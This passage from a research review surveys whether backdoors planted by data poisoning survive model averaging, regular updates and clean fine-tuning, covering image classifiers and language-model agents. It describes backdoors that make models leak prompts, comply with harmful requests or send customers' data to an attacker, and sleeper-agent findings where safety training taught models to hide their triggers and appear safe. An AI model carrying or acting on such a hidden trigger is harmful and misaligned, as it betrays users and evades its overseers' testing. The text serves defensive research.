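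Like voting, averaging fails if the models share a backdoor. A backdoor in the pre-trained model is part of W₀, so it stays at full strength after averaging unless fine-tuning has already weakened it. If the models all learned from the same poisoned documents, their weight changes probably contain similar backdoor vectors, and averaging preserves the shared part.

Averaging more models is safer if they don't share a backdoor, but nobody yet knows how many are enough. Averaging four to six models countered most of the backdoors in these experiments, but BadMerging survived when ten were averaged. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is purely experimental and that they have no theory for choosing the number. Averaging therefore provides no guarantee comparable to the certificates of a partitioned ensemble. In federated learning, many participants train one model together and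 their changes are averaged in every round, which gives an attacker repeated chances.

A downloaded model may also be a merge itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular language model, has more than 160 merged descendants on Hugging Face. A user who averages five of these descendants might include the same backdoored model several times.

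## How many regular updates does it take to remove a backdoor?

Voting and averaging both need several models, but a company with only one may still get some protection from its regular updates, because training on clean data can make a model forget a backdoor. The number of updates this takes varies. In experiments on image classifiers, some backdoors disappeared after one update and others faded slowly over several. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of training.

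*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how long backdoors last in models that receive regular updates. It defines a backdoor's survivability as the number of clean updates after poisoning ends during which the attack success rate (ASR) stays above a chosen threshold, set at 50% in the study.

Suppose the traffic-sign company updates its classifier every month, and the ASR of the yellow square is 95% after one clean update, 80% after two, 62% after three and 48% after four. The backdoor's survivability is three, although the trigger still works almost half the time after the fourth update.

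### Fifteen updates on drifting data

The inputs to a deployed model often change over time, which researchers call drift. Li and colleagues simulated drift with MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained an initial model on half of the training images and kept the other half for updates. For each of 15 updates, they rotated the digits another 4 degrees or shifted the hue of the photographs slightly further. Without updates, accuracy fell over the 15 rounds from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

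The models were small image classifiers (ResNet-9). Each update trained the model for five epochs on the new images at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data once, either in the initial training set or in the first update. The researchers tried three attacks. BadNets puts a small patch on the image, Blend mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. They repeated each experiment with five models and measured survivability over the 14 updates after the poisoning, so the highest possible score was 14.

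The success rate of all three attacks fell over the updates on both datasets, while clean accuracy stayed level. Two larger kinds of network showed the same trends.

Backdoors planted during initial training usually lasted longer than those planted during an update with the same poison ratio. Li and colleagues suggest that training from scratch spreads a backdoor more widely through the network. They add that attacking the initial model is riskier for the attacker, because the developer has more opportunity to inspect that model before deploying it.

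Visible triggers lasted longer too. Survivability increased when the researchers enlarged the BadNets patch, made the second picture in Blend less faint, or warped the image more strongly. WaNet, the least visible attack, had the lowest survivability. An attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that people are unlikely to notice and one that will last through many updates. A real object such as a sticker might avoid this tradeoff, since it is easy to see but doesn't look suspicious.

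Larger drift made the models lose the backdoor faster. When the new images differ more from the old ones, training has to change the parameters more, which also disturbs the backdoor. A company whose data hardly change from month to month can therefore expect less protection from its updates.

### Does more poison take longer to remove?

Li and colleagues also proved that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor from a simpler kind of model. Their proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point and curves upwards by at least a certain amount in every direction. Training on poisoned data minimises a mixture of two losses:

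L = αL_p + (1 − α)L_c

Here α is the poison ratio, L_p is the loss on poisoned examples and L_c is the loss on clean ones. The poison pulls the parameters away from the lowest point of L_c, and clean fine-tuning pulls them back. The theorem gives the number of training steps that brings them within a distance ε of that point:

T = αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_c))

σ_p and σ_c are the minimum curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses, and γ_p is the maximum curvature of the poisoned loss. Suppose both minimum curvatures are 1, γ_p is 1,000 and ε is 0.1. The formula then gives 100 steps for a poison ratio of 1%, 1,000 steps for 10% and 2,000 steps for 20%. More poison moves the model further from the clean solution, so returning to it takes more steps.

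These invented numbers illustrate how the formula behaves and don't estimate how long a real model needs. The theorem measures the distance between two sets of parameters, but it doesn't give the distance at which the ASR drops. It also assumes that the clean data come from the same source as the original data, so it leaves out drift. Finally, it requires the poisoned model to start fairly far from the clean solution, and a small amount of poison may not move the model that far.

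In the experiments, survivability at first increased with the poison ratio, as the theorem suggests. Beyond a certain ratio it decreased, eventually reaching zero for all three attacks on both datasets, which means the backdoors didn't outlast a single update. Li and colleagues call the decrease surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

The assumption of a single lowest point does not hold for neural networks. With a bowl-shaped loss, any shift away from the clean solution causes errors on clean data, which further training corrects. But a neural network has many sets of parameters that fit the clean data about equally well, some with a backdoor and some without. If the network is already at a backdoored solution, further training on clean data does little to move it, regardless of its distance from a clean solution. The poison ratio can therefore affect how long a backdoor persists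 in ways other than by changing that distance.

Heavy poisoning may make a backdoor easier to remove, because a network that keeps the backdoor separate from its ordinary task can lose one without the other. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) examined the internal representations of CIFAR-10 images in networks with a Blend backdoor. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster from real images of the attacker's target class. When 1% was poisoned, the two groups were mixed together.

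A simpler explanation for the initial rise in survivability may be that a very small amount of poison plants a weak backdoor, which needs little further weakening for its ASR to drop below 50%. In their other experiments, Li and colleagues made sure that backdoors in the initial model had an ASR of at least 99%, but they didn't do so when they varied the poison ratio.

### Faster learning, faster forgetting

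Raising the constant learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero in every case Li and colleagues tested. But after 15 updates at the highest rate, clean accuracy had also dropped, from 99% to 91% on the digits and from 92% to 60% on the photographs. Large steps move the parameters away from the backdoored solution but also keep them from settling into a good new one.

A changing learning rate avoided most of this damage. The schedule, taken from earlier work on language models, raises the rate steadily from zero to a peak (here 0.5) and then lowers it steadily back to zero. Most backdoors dropped below the 50% threshold within one update. After 15 updates, clean accuracy was still 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. The theorem's proof similarly uses a changing learning rate, which starts high and shrinks in proportion to the number of steps taken.

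Training for longer at the ordinary learning rate was less effective than changing the rate. Going from 5 to 20 epochs per update quadrupled the compute but, in most cases, lowered the backdoor's survivability only a little.

The ordinary rate of 0.01 gave the best clean accuracy in the researchers' tests, so a company that tunes its updates for accuracy alone may settle on a rate that lets backdoors last. With the rising and falling schedule, it would lose about one percentage point of accuracy on the photographs and none on the digits. It could use this schedule without knowing whether its model has a backdoor.

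Slow forgetting also makes detection harder, because a half-forgotten backdoor is more difficult to find. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign almost any image to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a trigger. The detector expresses the difference as an anomaly index and treats a value above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. TABOR, another detector, works similarly.

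Li and colleagues ran both detectors on CIFAR-10 models before and after one ordinary update:

| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse, before | Neural Cleanse, after | TABOR, before | TABOR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.13 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Blend | 3.35 | 1.52 | 3.11 | 2.12 |
| WaNet | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.01 | 1.45 |

Before the update, Neural Cleanse and TABOR both detected all three backdoors. Afterwards, TABOR detected one and Neural Cleanse detected none. Both had searched for changes that work on 99% of images, which a fading trigger no longer does. Lowering that threshold caused false alarms. Neural Cleanse gave clean models an average index of 2.27 when a change had to work on only half of the images, and TABOR gave them 3.31 when it had to work on a quarter. A company that wants to use such a detector should run it before the first update.

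### Updates that teach new tasks

Some updates teach a model a new task instead of adjusting it to slightly different data. Researchers call this continual learning and have developed methods that help a model keep its old skills as it learns new ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* describes a test in which a network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each. The attacker poisoned only the first task. BadNets and two other ordinary backdoors stopped working after two or three new tasks, even though the training method was designed to preserve the network's earlier answers.

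According to *Anchoring Bias* (2026), conventional backdoors also degrade during continual learning in models that handle both images and text, even if they work well at first. But *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that training methods designed to limit forgetting make backdoors in language models last longer.

This is plausible because some of these methods limit how far the parameters move. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* compared how far different methods moved the parameters between tasks in a small network that learned the MNIST digits two at a time. The average change was 3.93 for a method that penalises changes to important parameters and 9.52 for one that rehearses old examples. A company that uses a penalty like this to preserve its model's old skills may also preserve a backdoor.

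All three works also present new attacks that outlast such updates, so updates that weaken ordinary backdoors may not stop an attacker who plans for them.

### Fine-tuning as a deliberate defence

An owner who suspects a backdoor can fine-tune the model on clean data right away instead of waiting for the next update. Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether this works.

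Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found in *Fine-Pruning* that fine-tuning alone did not reliably remove backdoors. They tested backdoors triggered by a pair of sunglasses in a face recogniser, a noise pattern in a spoken-digit recogniser, and a Post-it note in a traffic-sign detector. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for the faces, but only from 77% to 43.5% for the digits and from 99.1% to 92.1% for the signs. They concluded that neurons which respond only to the trigger stay inactive on clean data, so fine-tuning does not change them.

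Fine-pruning, which removes the least active neurons first, reduced the ASR to 2% for the digits and 28.8% for the signs. The figure for the signs is high partly because any misreading of a sign counted as a success for the attacker. Li and colleagues point out that the method doesn't suit a model with regular updates, because pruning the model with each update would gradually lower its accuracy.

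Sha, He and colleagues (2022) seem to claim the reverse in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, but their results are less one-sided than the title and depend on what the owner fine-tunes the model to do.

Fine-tuning worked best on an encoder, a network that turns images into representations for use in other tasks. After one epoch of training on a new task, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.8% to 12.7%. Fine-tuning also worked fairly well on a classifier switched from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to CIFAR-10, which has ten. The ASR of BadNets fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch and to 22.1% after 100 epochs.

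But when a CIFAR-10 classifier kept its old task and trained on a clean version of its original data, the Blend backdoor still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs. This fits the results on drift, because a network needs large changes to learn a new task but hardly any to keep fitting familiar data.

Sha and colleagues overcame this with "super-fine-tuning", which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate between 0.0003 and 0.1, and later between 0.0003 and 0.001. The high rates erase the network's response to the trigger, and the low ones restore its accuracy. In the same test, Blend's ASR dropped to about 8%, with clean accuracy at about 94%. The training took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

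This test used a clean version of the entire training set. An owner with that much clean data could also retrain from scratch, though that would take more compute. With a fifth of the data, super-fine-tuning still reduced Blend's ASR to 4.4%, but with a tenth, the ASR was still 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 made up for the lack of data, lowering the ASR on CIFAR-100 from 98.8% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced clean accuracy by about four percentage points.

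The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned at a lower rate than is usual for training from scratch, because the final parameters should be close to the original ones. That is a sensible way to preserve a model's abilities, but it preserves a backdoor for the same reason. A lack of poisoned data can't explain the disagreement, since Liu and colleagues poisoned about 9% of their spoken digits and half of their traffic-sign images.

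### Leaving the sharp minimum

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined why ordinary fine-tuning changes a backdoored model so little. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blend backdoor for 100 epochs on a clean 5% subset of the original training data. The ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and most of the weights barely moved. The network already classified these images well, so its errors were too small to change the weights much.

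Their method, FT-SAM, creates larger errors on purpose. Before each training step, it calculates the small change ε to the weights w that would increase the loss on clean data the most. It then works out how to reduce the loss at that worse point, and applies this correction to the original weights:

new w = w − η∇L(w + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The method allows larger changes to larger weights because the researchers had noticed that neurons involved in a backdoor often have large weights.

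The table shows the ASR for five of the ten attacks they tested on CIFAR-10, each with a poison ratio of 10%.

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 93.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 98.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each image | 98.4% | 65.9% | 1.1% |
| Blend | Faint second picture | 97.7% | 82.2% | 4.9% |
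| Low-frequency | Smooth pattern | 99.1% | 93.9% | 3.8% |
| Average of all ten | | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated some backdoors, including BadNets and WaNet, but had little effect on others. Testing only those two would overstate how well it works as a defence.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, suggest why such methods work. A network's training ends near a minimum, a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. The more steeply the loss rises around a minimum, the sharper the minimum is. They measured the curvature of the loss during training and found that backdoored networks reached sharper minima than clean ones, probably because these networks had to fit both the clean and the poisoned data. Their mathematical argument shows only that the curvature of a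 backdoored network can be higher, so the measurements are the stronger evidence.

This would also help explain the effect of the learning rate. A high rate produces large steps, which carry a network out of sharp minima but can leave it inside wide ones.

Karim and colleagues designed their own method to move a network to a flatter minimum while protecting the parameters that matter most for clean data. They criticise FT-SAM for lowering clean accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, FT-SAM slightly raised average clean accuracy, from 91.2% to 92.1%, but a simplified version usually lowered it by about two percentage points in Min and colleagues' tests.

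### The problem of low poison ratios

Most of these experiments used a poison ratio of about 10%, which an attacker could rarely achieve in a large dataset. Min and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning worked against several attacks on CIFAR-10 at ratios of 10% and 20% but failed at 5% and below. At 1%, BadNets still had an ASR of 99.8% after fine-tuning. The simplified version of FT-SAM left an ASR of 3.0% at 5% poison, 23.7% at 1% and 43.0% at 0.5%.

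This casts some doubt on how well regular updates would work in practice. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in their main experiments, and backdoors seem comparatively easy to remove at that rate. An attacker who poisons 1% of the data might plant a backdoor that survives more updates.

Min and colleagues attribute the failure to the mixing of trigger and ordinary images in the network's representations, so their own method, Feature Shift Tuning, forces these representations to change. It gives the network's final layer new random weights, w, and then trains the whole network to minimise

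loss on clean data + λ(w · w₀)

where w₀ stands for the final layer's old weights and λ sets the strength of the second term. The product w · w₀ is large when the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones, so the training favours a final layer unlike the old one, and the earlier layers have to adapt to it. The method also fixes the overall size of w, since otherwise the training could make the second term as low as it liked.

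Across 19 combinations of attack and poison ratio on CIFAR-10, Feature Shift Tuning lowered the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5%, compared with 22.1% for the simplified FT-SAM. It took ten epochs on 2% of the original training data and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. It also reduced the ASR of an attack designed to mix the two kinds of image together from 83.0% to 1.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the average ASR after tuning was 0.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%. A company might accept that loss once to repair a suspect model, but probably not every month.

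### How far to trust these comparisons

Three of the studies tested ordinary fine-tuning against Blend on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and got different results. Sha and colleagues measured an ASR of 97.8% after fine-tuning, and Zhu and colleagues measured 82.2%, but Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning was effective against the attack. Min and colleagues used learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03, at least ten times the rate Sha and colleagues used, which may account for part of the difference.

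Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets. How well a defence worked varied substantially with the setup, and selected defences did much worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks than their inventors had reported.

More than 73% of the defences in the review had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full-size ImageNet. The vast majority had been tested only against attacks that give poisoned images false labels, and hardly any against an attacker who knew about the defence. The measurements of survivability have the same weaknesses. They come from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and from three attacks that use false labels and don't adapt to the updates. The drift consists of rotating digits or tinting photographs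 by a fixed amount each time. Real data change less evenly, and a month with almost no change may do little to weaken a backdoor.

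## Does later training remove a backdoor from a language model?

Later training removes some backdoors from language models but hardly affects others. The result depends on the amount and content of the clean training. A backdoor is most likely to disappear when the new examples contradict it, which ordinary training examples rarely do.

Language models get more varied later training than the image classifiers in the survivability studies. After a developer turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, other companies may fine-tune it for their own purposes, such as handling customers' orders. Any of these stages might remove a backdoor that an attacker planted earlier.

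### Poison in the pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after it has become a chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The attacker controlled 0.1% of these tokens (100 million), at random positions.

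The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant. An attacker can't know how the developer will later format conversations, so the documents imitated the formats of five existing chatbots. The format the researchers used afterwards was different from all five.

The researchers then trained every model on clean data in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on helpful conversations and on safe answers to harmful requests. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Each DPO example contains a request, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, and training minimises

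loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The expression in square brackets starts at 0. If the better answer becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the expression rises to log 4, or about 1.4, and the loss falls.

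The DPO formula contains only answers from the dataset. If no request in the dataset includes the attacker's trigger, the backdoored answer never appears as the rejected answer, y⁻, so DPO doesn't directly make it less likely.

Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. The first made a model write gibberish after a trigger. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, meaning roughly that another language model assigned the average token a probability below 1%. After both stages of clean training, the trigger still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on this measure.

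This attack gave similar results at poison ratios of 0.1% and 0.01%, and the backdoor clearly survived at 0.001%, which is a million tokens. This suggests that a fairly small amount of poison can still affect a finished chatbot, at least for a backdoor this simple. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoor needed even less poison, but they didn't test it against realistic safety training.

The second attack made a model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. For comparison, the researchers gave clean models a manually written request designed to extract their prompts. The smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less than its clean counterpart did with that request, but the larger ones leaked more.

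The third attack, a jailbreak, was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. It was the only one of the four attacks that did not persist. After the clean training, the researchers found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones.

The jailbreak trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text, sometimes with hints of unsafe content. Safety training may have removed the jailbreak, or the models may never have learned it properly. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the jailbreak's success rate before the clean training, but they printed one answer from that stage, in which the largest model was already rambling. They acknowledge that their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex pattern.

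### A slant that reaches every user

The fourth attack was meant to make a model favor one product over another or state something false. It had no trigger, so unlike a backdoor, it could affect every user who asked about the topic.

The researchers chose 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each pair, they put slanted answers to 40 questions into the pretraining data and kept ten other questions for testing. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One poisoned model claimed that California is slightly larger than Texas and gave invented areas for both states, although Texas is about 1.6 times as large.

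The test checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the attacker's choice than to its opposite. It therefore doesn't show how often users would receive the slanted answer.

Further training could in principle correct a false belief, such as one about whether Texas or California is larger, because the belief causes errors on ordinary questions. But the training data would have to include those questions, and general conversations rarely compare the areas of states. Similarly, a developer testing the model will notice the error only by asking the right factual question. This kind of test doesn't work for a preference between two brands of printer, which has no correct answer to check against.

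All of these results come from models trained on only 5% of the text that developers used for OLMo, the open language model on which they were based. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the full OLMo model of that size. Zhang and colleagues also used a lenient definition of persistence, counting any attack that had a measurable effect after the clean training.

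### Backdoors planted after pretraining

The best-known work on backdoors and safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term "sleeper agent" for a language model with a backdoor that makes it pursue a harmful aim. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training.

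In adversarial training, testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. The survey reports that this sometimes taught backdoored models to recognise their triggers better. The bad behaviour then became harder to find, and the models looked safe in tests.

One plausible explanation is that testers who don't know the trigger find inputs that only resemble it. Training on those inputs would teach the model to ignore them without removing its response to the real trigger. Ordinary clean training had a similar effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where similar inputs stopped activating the backdoor before the real trigger did.

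Zhang and colleagues contrast their own failed jailbreak with these findings, pointing out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining and before safety training. It is unclear whether a real attacker could get that access to a developer's training. But a supplier who publishes a finished model can train it on anything, so the experiment is still relevant to people who download models.

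In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) first fine-tuned Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests without a trigger. The models then answered between 80% and 100% of the harmful requests in two test sets. Further fine-tuning on only 20 examples of refusals, with 400 ordinary conversations added for the Llama models, reduced this to between 0% and 6%. A backdoor that made the models comply only when a trigger was present strongly resisted this kind of repair.

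The difference probably arises because a model that openly answers harmful requests gets all 20 repair examples wrong, whereas a backdoored model already refuses those requests, since they don't contain the trigger.

This may also help explain why the pretraining jailbreak disappeared. A newly pretrained model has not learned to refuse harmful requests, so safety training has to change its response to them in general, and that change may extend to requests with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues also took the harmful requests in their poisoned data from one of the datasets they used for safety training, which may have made the jailbreak easier to overwrite than one about subjects that the safety training did not cover.

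### Agents that leak data

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on agents, notes that a backdoor may affect an agent's plans, commands and memory as well as what it writes, and can stay dormant until the agent reaches a particular stage of using its tools. Clean training that never includes that stage may do little to weaken the backdoor.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested whether a company could clean a backdoored agent by fine-tuning it. In the paper's scenario, the attacker publishes a backdoored model, and the company downloads it and trains it on clean examples. When the trigger is present, the agent sends private information to the attacker's server.

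The experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and two standard tests. In τ-Bench, an agent uses software tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on websites. The triggers were pieces of harmless-looking text, such as a privacy notice in a customer's record.

For τ-Bench, the researchers planted the backdoor in retail conversations, with a poison ratio of 50%. This ratio is realistic here because the supplier controls all the data. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. In each case, 70 were airline conversations and the rest were general tool use. The attack success rate (ASR) on airline tasks stayed above 90%, while the agent became better at its tasks. On WebArena, the ASR stayed close to 100% after training on thousands of clean examples.

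They also tried LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate was still 100% after training on 500 or 1,000 clean examples.

The full fine-tuning on τ-Bench used a tenth of the learning rate the researchers had used to plant the backdoor, and its two passes through 5,000 examples took only about 310 training steps. A higher learning rate might have weakened the backdoor, since high rates were very effective against backdoors in image classifiers. But the low rate can't fully explain why the backdoor survived, because it also survived on WebArena, where the rates were at least ten times higher. The airline test was also small, with 25 tasks that the agent attempted three times each.

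A company that judged models by their performance might well choose the backdoored one. Before any clean training, a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters completed 39.1% of the shop tasks, compared with 22.6% for the original model. Most of this improvement came from training on shop conversations, since a model trained only on clean conversations completed 41.7%.

Boisvert and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas developers often train agents further with reinforcement learning. They expect that reinforcement learning would be unlikely to remove the backdoor and might even strengthen it. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it. In one of their examples, the agent sends a customer's details to the attacker and then changes the customer's order as requested. A reward that depends only on whether the order is right would be the same if the agent had not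 sent the details.

They suggest that future work could reward or penalise each step instead of only the final result. That requires a judge that can recognise a malicious step, which can be hard. When they tested language models as guards, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and raised false alarms in 89% of harmless cases. Sending data to another system can be a normal part of an agent's work, so whether it is malicious depends on what the user asked for and what happened earlier.

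All but one of the authors belong to ServiceNow Research, so these findings come largely from one laboratory. Hu and colleagues provide some independent support, because a backdoor from pretraining survived clean training in their largest agent.

### Why the results differ

The table compares experiments that planted harmful behaviour and then trained the model on clean data.

| Behaviour | When the attacker planted it | Later clean training | Result | Source |
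|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Up to 100% of prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
| Slanted beliefs, no trigger | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Slant remained | Zhang and colleagues |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | No consistent increase in unsafe answers | Zhang and colleagues |
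| Harmful answers, no trigger | Fine-tuning | 20 refusals, with or without 400 ordinary conversations | 0–6% of requests | Cao and colleagues |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 100,000 clean examples | ASR close to 0% | Souly and colleagues |
| Leaking data after a trigger | Fine-tuning | Up to 5,000 clean examples on τ-Bench | ASR above 90% | Boisvert and colleagues |

The last two rows suggest that the amount of clean training matters. Souly and colleagues used at least 20 times as many clean examples as Boisvert and colleagues did on τ-Bench. The models, triggers and learning rates also differed, so the comparison can't show how many examples would have removed the agent's backdoor. But a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few thousand examples shouldn't assume that any backdoor is gone.

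Far fewer examples can work if they target the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found with one that made the model switch languages. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require the defender to know the trigger in advance. Masked diffusion models start with an answer that is all blanks and can fill in several at once, instead of writing one token after another. Two earlier studies found that clean fine-tuning left backdoors in these models intact.

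The method hides each token of a prompt in turn and measures how much this changes the model's predicted answer and how well the token fits its context. A token that strongly influences the answer but fits its context poorly is probably a trigger. In tests with two attacks and four models, the method detected 99.3% of prompts with a trigger and falsely flagged 5% of clean ones.

The defender then uses the suspected trigger to guide a short round of training on 512 clean prompts. A frozen copy of the backdoored model supplies the answers to imitate, so nobody has to write them. This works because a backdoored model still answers normally when the trigger is absent. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% to 1%, and the models remained about as useful on clean prompts.

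However, the defender has to find a prompt that contains the trigger, which may not happen until somebody attacks the model. The method also relies on diffusion models' ability to fill in a missing token at any position, which ordinary language models don't directly offer because they predict only the next token.

The effect of the stage of insertion is harder to judge. A backdoor from pretraining has to survive all later stages, whereas one that a supplier adds to a finished chatbot may only have to survive a customer's fine-tuning. But none of these studies planted the same backdoor at both stages and then gave the models the same clean training. The jailbreak that failed to persist differed from the ones that persisted in its stage of insertion, but also in how well the model had learned it and whether the model had already learned to refuse.

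The evidence on model size is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* among the studies suggesting larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, but they also cite one that found no clear relationship. In their own experiments, larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-leaking attack, while the other attacks showed no clear pattern.

In *Malice in Agentland*, the larger of two models carried a backdoor over to a new task more reliably. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned both models on shop conversations with a poison ratio of 5%, then tested them on airline tasks. The attack success rate was 82.1% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 1.0% for the one with 3 billion. At a poison ratio of 50%, the rates were 98.1% and 54.6%. But at 5%, the smaller model had also learned the backdoor less well, with a success rate of 47.0% on shop tasks compared with 99.7% for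 the larger one. These figures show that size can affect how well a model learns and generalises a backdoor, but they don't show whether it affects how well the backdoor resists removal.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers of large models test how their own training affects backdoors. The developers would add harmless backdoors to the pretraining data, in different amounts, and check at the end of training which ones still work. Since they would know the triggers, they could also measure the attack success rate after every stage. The results would come from models of full commercial size, which few outside researchers can afford to train.

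## Why do some backdoors survive updates that remove others?

Clean training weakens a backdoor when the changes that improve a model's ordinary answers also make the attacker's answer less likely. This depends on how the ordinary and backdoored behaviours share the model's parameters. A simple formula describes the effect of each small update.

### How one clean update changes a backdoor

The formula uses gradients. The gradient of a loss contains one number for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises if that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. To lower the loss, a training step subtracts from each parameter its number times the learning rate η.

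A backdoored model has two losses that matter here. The clean loss measures its errors on ordinary examples, and the owner's training reduces it. The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the attacker's answer to inputs with the trigger. The owner can't calculate the backdoor loss without knowing the trigger, but clean training changes it all the same. After one small step on clean data,

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (g_clean · g_backdoor)

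where g_clean and g_backdoor are the gradients of the two losses. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two numbers for each parameter and add up the results. If the inner product is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is near zero, the step spares the backdoor, and if it is positive, the step strengthens it.

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier has only two parameters, one that responds to octagons and one that responds to yellow squares. Clean photographs contain octagons but no yellow squares, so the gradient on them might be (−2, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the octagon parameter by 0.2 and leaves the yellow-square parameter unchanged.

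A stop sign with a yellow square on it is still an octagon, so a stronger response to octagons makes the model less likely to answer "speed limit". The backdoor's gradient might therefore be (1, −4). The inner product is −2 × 1 + 0 × (−4) = −2, so the update raises the backdoor loss by 0.2, weakening the backdoor without changing the yellow-square parameter.

If the backdoor didn't depend on octagons, its gradient would be (0, −4), the inner product would be 0, and the backdoor would survive. If an attacker made the octagon parameter help the backdoor, the gradient might be (−1, −4). The inner product would then be 2, and the same update would lower the backdoor loss by 0.2.

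This also explains why high learning rates remove backdoors faster and why a model that already fits its data keeps them. The clean gradient in such a model is close to zero, so more training on the same data changes little. But the formula is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear near the current parameters. The gradients change over thousands of steps, so the sign of the inner product at the start doesn't determine whether the backdoor survives.

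### Backdoors that clean training barely touches

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues studied 14 attacks on image classifiers. They found that for most of the attacks, the clean and backdoor gradients were roughly at right angles, so their inner product was close to zero.

They also proved that a backdoor survives unchanged if the total change made by clean training is at a right angle to the gradient of the model's output on a triggered input. Under the straight-slope approximation,

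output after = output before + gradient of output · change in parameters

and the last term is zero. In one test, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 10 epochs on data with a BadNets backdoor and then for 100 epochs on clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 100%.

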